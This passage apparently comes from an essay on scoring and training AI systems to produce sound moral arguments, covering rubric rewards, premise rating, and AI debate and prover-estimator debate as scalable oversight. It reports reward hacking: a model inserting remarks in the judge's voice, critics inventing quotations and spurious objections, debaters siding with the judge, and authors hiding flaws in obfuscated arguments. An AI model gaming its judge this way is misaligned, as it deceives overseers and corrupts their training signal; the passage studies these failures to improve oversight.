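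Mahmoud and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters against either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they measured the share of criteria newly credited to the model that all three leading models on a panel marked as unmet. With the weak judge, that share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent. The weak judge's scores also kept rising after the panel's had stopped improving, so the reward did not show that training had gone on too long.

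Both judges mistakenly gave full credit when a response met only part of a criterion, credited claims that the response had only implied, and accepted a related point in place of the required one. Crediting implied claims would be especially common with moral arguments, which often leave premises unstated. Reconstruction also supplies missing premises, but it lists them, so raters can reject them.

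A stronger judge solved only part of the problem. In the medical run with that judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent when it did not. On seven-point scales, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

The likely reason is that 90.2 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6 percent rewarded them for being accurate or leaving something out. It is much easier to list what a good answer contains than every way an answer can go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this explanation rests on correlations, and they trained each version only once. But *MoReBench* has a similar imbalance. Judging by its published figures, criteria with negative weights make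 up only about a tenth of the total weight.

*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in a rubric before training starts, and describes an earlier method that drops some criteria at random at each step so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed with deliberately biased judges to study how models learn to exploit those biases. These methods may make a rubric harder to exploit, but a moral rubric also needs someone to decide which premises are true.

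### Where the weak point moves

Anyone can make an argument valid by adding a premise, so a validity check moves the flaw in a sophistical argument into its premises. When an argument is not deductive, Ryu, Chu and colleagues deliberately add the premise "If these premises are true, then the conclusion is true." For the appeal to nature, the added premise would be "If eating meat is natural, then eating meat is good."

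A conditional premise added to make an argument valid contains the conclusion, so the conclusion can't be hidden while that premise is checked. *ReviewScore* gave no weight to premises that annotators considered trivial when averaging premise scores, and it notes that conditionals added for validity are often trivially true. In a moral argument, the conditional may look like a formality but may be the most disputable premise.

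A developer could require a general premise instead, such as "what is natural is good", which raters can test against counterexamples like smallpox, which is natural but harmful. This could be unfair to the author, who may have meant something narrower. That is less of a risk with Singer's argument, because he states his general principle and invites readers to test it.

Scoring premises separately makes a shift in a term's meaning harder to notice. "Morally significant" appears in premises 2 and 3 of Singer's argument. If it covers modest losses, such as giving up a child's music lessons, premise 2 requires little and is easy to accept, but premise 3 is doubtful because serious giving would involve losses like that. If it covers only grave losses, premise 3 is easy to accept, but premise 2 is demanding.

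| Reading of "morally significant" | Premise 2 | Premise 3 | Guaranteed chance that both are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers modest losses | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Covers only grave losses | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Modest in premise 2, grave in premise 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Raters who read each premise in its most plausible sense will produce the last row, even though no single meaning of the phrase supports it. The solver won't detect the change in meaning either if the translation uses one symbol for both meanings. Whoever reconstructs the argument should therefore define ambiguous terms before raters see the premises.

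Raters may also change their scores once they see the conclusion. The rater who gave the premises 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 is committed to giving the conclusion at least 0.3. If she sees it and gives it only 0.1, she is inconsistent, and has to either raise that figure or lower her premise scores by a total of 0.2. Logic doesn't determine which she should do. She might lower premise 2 to 0.4 because she doesn't want to give up her money, or because she hadn't realized how much the premise required. Singer warns that the principle only looks uncontroversial.

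Hiding the conclusion stops raters from lowering a premise's score because they dislike the conclusion, but it also stops them from using the conclusion to notice a real flaw in the premise. A developer could collect scores both before and after raters see the conclusion, and ask anyone who lowers a score to name a different case in which the premise fails. A rater who can name one has a reason for the change that doesn't depend on disliking Singer's conclusion.

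### Is the drowning child evidence?

Premise 2 received the lowest score, and the drowning child case is its best-known support. Course notes from Pomona College use the case as evidence that the principle is probably correct, because we are sure that we should save the child and the principle best explains why.

A case supports a principle only if our verdict on the case is more likely to be right when the principle is true than when it is false. The pond case counts against the view that we never owe strangers any help. But it doesn't favor Singer's principle over a rival principle that we must rescue people in immediate danger in front of us when we can do so with little sacrifice. Both principles imply that we must save the child, but the rival implies no duty to give to famine relief.

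Singer therefore has to argue that the differences between the pond and a famine don't matter. He says that distance is irrelevant if we accept any principle of impartiality. He then adds bystanders who can see the child and do nothing, to show that other people's inaction doesn't excuse us. This version is better evidence than the original because it tests one of the disputed differences. Utilitarianism.net's *Study Guide* to the article lists further objections under "salience", "repeatability" and "emergencies", and we can test those in the same way. If there were a child in the pond every morning, many people might think it would eventually be permissible to walk past. Singer could answer that the sacrifice would by then be significant, but that answer would also limit how much his weaker principle requires us to give.

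The Pomona notes make two further objections. The first, which seems right, is that muddy clothes are a trivial cost, so the case cannot support the stronger principle, which can require severe sacrifices. The second is that, under the weaker principle, a promise to meet someone for lunch would cancel the duty to save the child, because breaking a promise is morally significant. But premise 2 only gives conditions under which we must help, and doesn't imply that we need not help in other cases. So the lunch date doesn't refute the premise, though it does show that the weaker principle cannot fully explain why we must save the child.

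The pond case is thus good evidence for a modest duty of rescue and weaker evidence for the principle Singer needs. It may still make that principle much more attractive, because someone who has just agreed about the child can easily feel that they have agreed to the general rule. A developer could test for this effect by showing one group of raters the principle alone, a second group the principle with the pond story, and a third group the principle with a plain statement that we should save a life even if it means muddying our clothes. The story and the plain statement provide much the same evidence, so if the story raises the principle's score much more, the difference is probably due to the story's appeal.

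### What a rater should score

Philosophers disagree about how anyone can tell whether a moral premise is true, and their answers would give raters different tasks.

Many people treat intuitions, judgments that seem right without further argument, as evidence. On this view, raters should judge many particular cases, and the developer should score a principle by how well it fits their verdicts. For premise 2, the cases would include the pond, the pond with bystanders and a child in danger far away. One objection is that we have no independent way to check moral intuitions, and even philosophers' verdicts can depend on the order of the cases. Defenders can reply that we also have to use perception to check perception, and that we can give more weight to intuitions that survive reordering and rewording. This reply justifies using intuitions with care, but a stable intuition can still be a shared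 prejudice.

In reflective equilibrium, a method named by the philosopher John Rawls, we adjust principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. Someone might keep premise 2 and conclude that buying new clothes is often wrong, or keep their view about clothes and restrict the premise. Raters using this method would work through a premise's consequences, then score how well it fits everything else they believe. They would need to see the conclusion to do this, so the method conflicts with blind scoring. Two careful people could also reach different but equally coherent views, and more reflection might not remove the resulting difference in their scores.

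A debunking argument tries to show that we would hold a belief whether or not it was true. Singer uses something like this to answer the objection that most people regard aid as charity, not duty. Drawing on the philosopher J. O. Urmson, he suggests that societies need rules against killing and stealing to survive, but don't need their members to help outsiders. That could explain why we condemn thieves and not people who ignore famines, without showing that we are right to. Raters using this approach would score how reliable the source of a judgment is. However, it is hard to decide which judgments to debunk. Evolution may explain our urge to save a child in front of us in the same way, and then Singer's pond example loses its force too. Even a successful debunking argument removes a reason for believing a premise without showing that the premise is false.

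Moral realists hold that moral premises are true or false whatever anyone thinks, and these three approaches are easiest to understand on that view. Anti-realists reject it. Some, called error theorists, think that all claims about moral duties are false, so a rater could never find a sound argument for a moral duty. Others keep the idea of soundness but reinterpret it, for example by counting a moral premise as true if people would accept it after informed reflection.

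This last view would give a developer something to measure. Raters would learn the relevant facts, hear the case for each side, take some time and then say whether they accept the premise. Other raters, or a reward model, could learn to predict the result. Soundness would then be closely related only to persuasiveness under good conditions. An argument that persuades a hurried reader but not the same reader a week later would score badly.

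The developer would still have to define informed reflection without assuming which premises people should accept after it. If different groups reflected carefully and still disagreed, premise 2 could be true for one group and false for another, and the developer would have to choose whose reflection to train on.

A realist could use the same procedure but would treat the result as evidence of whether a premise is true, not as what makes it true. The realist and the anti-realist would disagree if, for example, all the members of a slaveholding society considered the facts and arguments at length and still accepted slavery. A realist can say that they are mistaken. An anti-realist of this kind has to show that their reflection was faulty or accept that their premise is true for them.

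## Scoring an argument by whether it survives the best rebuttal

Raters who score premises one at a time have to think of the objections themselves. A developer could instead have an opponent make the most damaging rebuttal they can find, let the argument's author reply, and then score how well the argument stands up. In the prosecutor experiment, for example, an opponent could have raised the evidence that the prosecutor left out.

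As a formula, the survival score of an argument $a$ is

$$S(a) = \min_b \, \max_c \; J(a, b, c),$$

where $b$ is a rebuttal, $c$ is the author's reply and $J$ is the judge's confidence in the argument after reading all three. Suppose a judge is 80 percent confident in an argument at first. One rebuttal lowers that to 30 percent, but a good reply brings it back to 70. Another rebuttal lowers it only to 60, and no reply helps. The score is 0.6, because the second rebuttal does more lasting damage.

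### A game between two AIs

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue before a human judge. Each debater states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. They wanted to supervise systems whose work is too hard for people to check directly. A novice at the board game Go can't tell whether a professional's move is good, but can see who won once two strong players have finished. In the same way, a judge who can't evaluate a whole argument may be able to settle the one small point on which two able debaters still disagree.

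The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the best strategy for both debaters.

Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the digit and took turns revealing single pixels to a third program, the judge. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. After six pixels, the judge favored the right digit 88.9 percent of the time, compared with 59.4 percent when the pixels were random. In these games, the dishonest program had to name its digit at the start. When it could change its claim during the game, the honest program won only 74.4 percent of the time. This suggests that anyone making a moral argument should have to commit to its conclusion and definitions before hearing the rebuttal, because the argument is much harder to refute if the meaning of a word like "natural"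 can change in the reply.

The debaters could choose which pixels to show but could not fake them, whereas a moral argument can include a false premise that the judge cannot check. Irving and colleagues said it was easy to doubt that debate would work for complex moral questions, and wondered whether people could be argued out of mistaken moral sentiments. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raised the broader question of whether lying is harder than telling the truth when statements can't easily be fact-checked.

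### Which arguments are left standing

Computer scientists already had a way to work out which arguments survive an exchange. In 1995, Phan Minh Dung introduced argumentation frameworks, which ignore the arguments' content and record only which arguments attack which others. Suppose a journalist has promised a source anonymity, and the police want the source's name because it could help them find a missing man.

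> A. The journalist should keep the name secret, because she promised to.
> B. She should reveal it, because the man may die if the police don't find him.
> C. The police have already found the man, and he is safe.

Suppose argument B attacks argument A, and argument C attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so we accept C and reject B. We can then accept A, because its only attacker has been rejected. The same procedure works for larger disputes. We accept every argument that nothing attacks, discard the arguments that the accepted ones attack, and repeat until nothing changes.

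This shows what a right of reply does, but the framework takes the attacks as given. Someone still has to decide whether C is true and whether it answers B. An argument that nobody has attacked also stands, however bad it is.

Now suppose the man is still missing. The journalist can't both keep the name secret and reveal it, so A and B attack each other, and the procedure accepts neither. Trevor Bench-Capon's 2003 value-based version labels each argument with the value it promotes, which is keeping promises for A and saving life for B. An attack fails if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's value.

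| What the audience ranks higher | The man is still missing | The police have found him |
|---|---|---|
| Saving life | B stands | A and C stand |
| Keeping promises | A stands | A and C stand |

Bench-Capon ranks facts above every other value, so C, a factual argument, defeats B for every audience. Without such a fact, the audience's values determine which argument survives, and a developer who trains on one judge's verdicts is partly training on that judge's values. One ranking of values may still be better than the other, but the procedure can't determine which.

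### Does an opponent help the judge?

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) proposes measuring a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer. That requires questions with known answers, which most of the experiments have used.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), two AI debaters read a story that the judge could not see and argued for different answers to a question about it. Judges did better after a debate than after a consultancy, in which one AI argues for a single answer and the judge asks it questions. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, though one might fear the reverse when a persuader has no opponent. But part of the benefit may have come from the debaters quoting a text the judge lacked. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and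 colleagues, 2024) also studied tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, and on those tasks debate was little better than having the judge answer alone. Ethics is closer to these tasks, because no debater can look up the answer in a hidden text.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) partly explains why the results differ. In its experiments, weaker models judged whether a stronger model's answers to programming and logic problems were right, with or without a critic's comments. The critic improved their judgments by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. It helped only when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked its claims instead of repeating them. Judgments improved mainly because judges approved fewer wrong answers. Five pairings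 are too few to establish a rule, and no one knows how to measure whether a critic is better than a judge at recognizing false moral premises.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with people. Across several experiments, 507 people each chose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, read an exchange and then chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three arguments of up to 100 words. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

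| Judges and format | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| People who would later discuss the question in groups, debate | 52.0 | 63.0 |
| People, consultancy | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B, debate | 72.3 | 47.5 |

The first row is the main result, and its gain is the only statistically significant one in the three rows for people. It probably overstates the benefit, because this group started below the 50 percent that guessing would produce, and a second round of guesses would have brought it closer to 50 anyway. The second group started near 50 percent and still gained 11 points, which suggests that debate helps, although that gain alone could be due to chance. The final gap of 9 points between the first debate group and the consultancy group could also be due to chance, since the percentages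 imply only about 90 people in one and 80 in the other. Rahman and colleagues had found smaller gains in 2025, on disputed claims about COVID-19 and climate change.

These are encouraging results about facts. In both studies, a judge who changed her mind could be moving toward an answer the researchers knew was right.

### Training against an opponent

The debaters in those experiments had not been trained to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard mathematics problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the ratings.) The same model played both the author of a solution and its critic. A weaker model, kept fixed during training, judged each exchange eight times. The author's reward was the share of verdicts in its favor, and the critic's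 was the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the author's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The author learned to insert remarks in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained such remarks. The author did not learn this trick when it was trained with a critic. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic, and stayed near that peak as training continued. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent.

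The staying power matters more than the two extra points, because a developer training on moral arguments, unlike one training on mathematics, would not see accuracy start to fall and so would not know when to stop.

In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer rebuttals and won nearly every exchange, so Kenton and colleagues limited it to 150 words. They think a critic will exploit the judge unless something restrains it. Some versions of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because it was rewarded for making the author lose. In training on moral arguments, the same incentive could favor those that are hard to nitpick over those that are sound. A word limit also leaves little room to explain a subtle flaw.

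The evidence on letting the author answer the critic is mixed. A reply made no clear difference with the ordinary judge. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict, the critic began to invent quotations and accuse the author of misreading the question, and a reply helped the judge stay accurate for longer. Elasky and colleagues found no measurable benefit from further rounds after the first critique. A reply may therefore help mainly when the judge can't spot a bad rebuttal without it. Judges of moral arguments may often need that help, so the reply is probably worth keeping.

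Not every experiment with trained debaters has gone as well. In a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues on easier mathematics problems, the author's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues warn that in subjective areas a judge may find it much harder to tell a plausible argument from a sound one. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, raises a related problem for models trained on their own judgments, because a model that is shown an answer does not reliably judge whether it is correct.

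### Debates without an answer key

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested debate on 145 subjective questions, most of them moral, such as whether a doctor should perform a life-saving operation that the patient's insurance won't cover. They first asked four models for their views several times, and kept only the questions on which each model's answer stayed the same when the question was reworded. The models then debated each other, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

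When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more often in all but one of the pairings. This is a problem for the survival score, because a right of reply gives the argument's author the last word. Having both sides write at the same time removes the advantage, but then neither side can answer the other's final point. Irving and colleagues suggested holding two debates with the order reversed and judging them together, which seems better if the developer has the resources for both.

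Debaters also won more often when arguing for what they already believed. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A simpler explanation is that the judge shared many of the debaters' beliefs. In debates where both sides wrote at once, the judge chose the same side of a given question 84.5 percent of the time, regardless of which models argued which side. If most models agree that the doctor should operate, a debater who believes this will usually win even if it argues no better than its opponent.

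The researchers then had another model, GPT-5, compare single arguments for and against each debater's belief. It rated the arguments *against* the belief as clearer and more relevant, so the arguments rated better individually were more often on the losing side of the debates. This shows that a survival score and an ordinary quality rating can rank arguments differently. Because the questions had no answer key, it doesn't show whether the ratings or the debates were closer to the truth.

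Before some debates, the models read a description of a judge who probably disagreed with them, then chose a side. They often switched to the judge's side. A developer who lets debaters choose their positions should therefore not tell them what the judge believes.

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, studied how participants' values affect a debate. They used 131 everyday relationship dilemmas, chosen because people disagreed about who was to blame. In each debate, a model played two imaginary people who had started with different verdicts, each with an assigned age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. The two argued for up to five turns, rated who was more to blame after each turn, and stopped early if they agreed.

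Ideology and personality had the largest effects on the verdicts. Libertarian characters reached agreement most often, while authoritarian ones took longer and agreed less often. Appeals to emotion and to the speaker's credibility became less common as the debates went on, which might mean that debaters rely more on reasons when they face opposition. But a model scored those appeals, and the characters may reflect stereotypes about how libertarians and authoritarians argue. The results fit Bench-Capon's account, in which the same argument can succeed with one audience and fail with another, but they don't test the survival score directly because the debates ended in agreement rather than a judge's decision.

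### A judge who can still be swayed

The judge can still respond to style when an argument has an opponent. A defender of the survival score can reply that both sides are equally good at persuading, especially if the same model plays both, so the effects of style should largely cancel out.

This reply works for fluency and confidence, which either side can use, but less well for appeal that only one side has. An argument that appeals to the judge's values has an advantage that the other side can't match through skill, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's steady preferences suggest that this advantage can be large. Irving and colleagues had the same worry about people, who tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion.

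They suggested using several judges and giving more weight to the better ones. In the 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues combined people's choices after the debate, weighting each by the person's confidence, and the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy.

Panels of AI judges need some variety. In one experiment, researchers gave each judge a true or false starting belief and had it discuss the debate with six others. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority abandoned correct answers 16.5 percent of the time and wrong ones 8.6 percent. When the panel had different models and assigned backgrounds, they abandoned correct answers 11.1 percent of the time and wrong ones 27.8 percent, so discussion helped the correct side.

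All of this depends on checkable facts. A developer can decide which judges deserve more weight by checking how often they are right. In a dispute that weighs keeping a promise against saving lives, she could test whether judges notice logical errors or false factual claims, but she has no such test for how they rank the two values. Averaging the verdicts of varied judges would make the result depend less on any one person's values, but it would still measure what those judges value.

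### An opponent who misses the flaw

This rule tests an argument against the most damaging rebuttal an opponent can find, so a weak opponent makes every argument look stronger. Suppose an argument has one fatal flaw, and each rebuttal the opponent drafts has a 10 percent chance of exposing it. If the opponent drafts eight rebuttals independently, the flaw goes unnoticed 43 percent of the time, compared with about 3 percent for 32 drafts.

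Training that rewards arguments for surviving rebuttal will also favor arguments whose flaws the opponent tends to miss. An opponent may be good enough at the start of training but not later. Human opponents would have trouble keeping up, given that AI has out-argued champion debaters.

The obvious remedy is to train the critic along with the author. Kenton and colleagues found some support for this in preliminary experiments, where critics that did not learn during training were no better than having no critic. When one model plays both roles, the critic improves as the author does.

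When the same model writes the argument and the rebuttal, both have the same blind spots. If the model has learned to accept that what is natural is good, it may never think of smallpox as a counterexample, either as author or as critic. Planting flaws in good arguments, as in the tests of style controls, would reveal some of these blind spots. It would help less with disputed moral premises, since people often can't agree on what would count as a counterexample.

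A critic that finds the flaw in an argument must still convince the judge of it. Kenton and colleagues trained one critic to recognize wrong solutions and another to convince the judge of the right verdict, using the correct answers to reward both. The first learned well, but the second improved slowly. The researchers suggest that the judge may have changed its verdict too rarely or too inconsistently for the second critic to learn from it.

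### Flaws that neither side can find

The case for a policy can depend on dozens of forecasts and principles, and a single false one may be enough to ruin it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain how an author could exploit this. In their example, the author claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can tell from a quick test that the number is not prime, but there is no known fast way to find its factors. The author divides the possible factors into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. The critic knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which, so it will probably challenge a true one and lose. Arguments of this kind also arose without prompting in earlier experiments.

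In prover-estimator debate, the author (the prover) still breaks the argument into smaller claims, but the critic (the estimator) estimates how likely each claim is to be true instead of having to pick out the false one. The author then picks one estimate, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down further. This continues until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge. The author gains if it can show that the critic's estimates were wrong.

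Suppose exactly one of 100 claims is false and neither the author nor the critic knows which. The critic can give every claim a 99 percent chance of being true and still hold that the whole argument fails. If the author picks a claim at random, it will almost certainly be true, and the critic's estimate will be off by only one percentage point, so the author gains almost nothing from hiding the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a critic with computing power comparable to the author's can defend itself in this way against any dishonest argument, on average.

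In return, some honest arguments lose. An honest author can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the claims produce only small doubts about the conclusion. More exactly, whenever each claim has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability $\rho\epsilon$ of changing, for some fairly small number $\rho$. (The original definition of stability contained an error that undermined the main theorem, which a revision in July 2026 corrected.)

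If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most of them do has a $\rho$ of 4. An argument that depends on all of its 100 premises has a $\rho$ of 100, because doubts add up just as they did when raters scored premises separately. Singer's argument for famine relief has only three premises, so its $\rho$ is 3, which is better. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend treating arguments with many premises this strictly, arguing that people should be wary of a conclusion that depends on many imprecise judgments all being right.

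Their reply is good for long arguments about facts, and it would also help with the factual parts of a moral argument, such as a forecast of how many lives a policy would save. But the proof assumes that the human judgment at the end is correct. In the journalist's case, the debate might end on whether the police have found the man, which a phone call could settle. It might also end on whether a promise to a source can outweigh a life, which is the premise that people already disagree about. The protocol is also untested in this work, which offers proofs and recommends experiments but trains no debaters.

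### When both arguments survive

While the man is missing, the arguments for keeping and for breaking the journalist's promise may both hold up well against their best rebuttals, so both could score highly. The survival score would then have the same weakness as a reward for changing minds, which a model can get by arguing either side.

A developer could make the two arguments compete directly, so that only one can win. That would give a clear reward, but as Bench-Capon's framework shows, the winner would depend on which value the judge ranks higher.

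Bench-Capon separates arguments that stand for every audience from those that stand for only some. A developer could have judges with different values score the same exchange and reward only the arguments that survive with all of them. This would work well where a fact decides the matter, as it does once the police have found the man. In other disputes, it could let the worst audience veto a good argument. An argument against slavery would fail if one audience ranked property above freedom.

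The author could also make the ranking a condition and argue that if saving a life matters more than keeping this promise, the journalist should reveal the name. That argument could survive rebuttal before any audience, and it would make clear what the disagreement is about. The journalist would still need to know whether saving a life does matter more.

Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding debaters who admit that they can't settle a question and successfully defend that answer against an opponent. A model could then win by arguing that the promise and the man's life both give the journalist real reasons and that it can't show which is stronger. This would correct some of the false confidence that a contest encourages. But if the reward is too large, debaters will learn to say that nothing can be known. A developer can check for this on factual questions by including some with known answers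 and seeing whether the debaters still say they can't settle them. To do the same for moral questions, she would first have to decide which ones have answers that a good debater should be able to defend.
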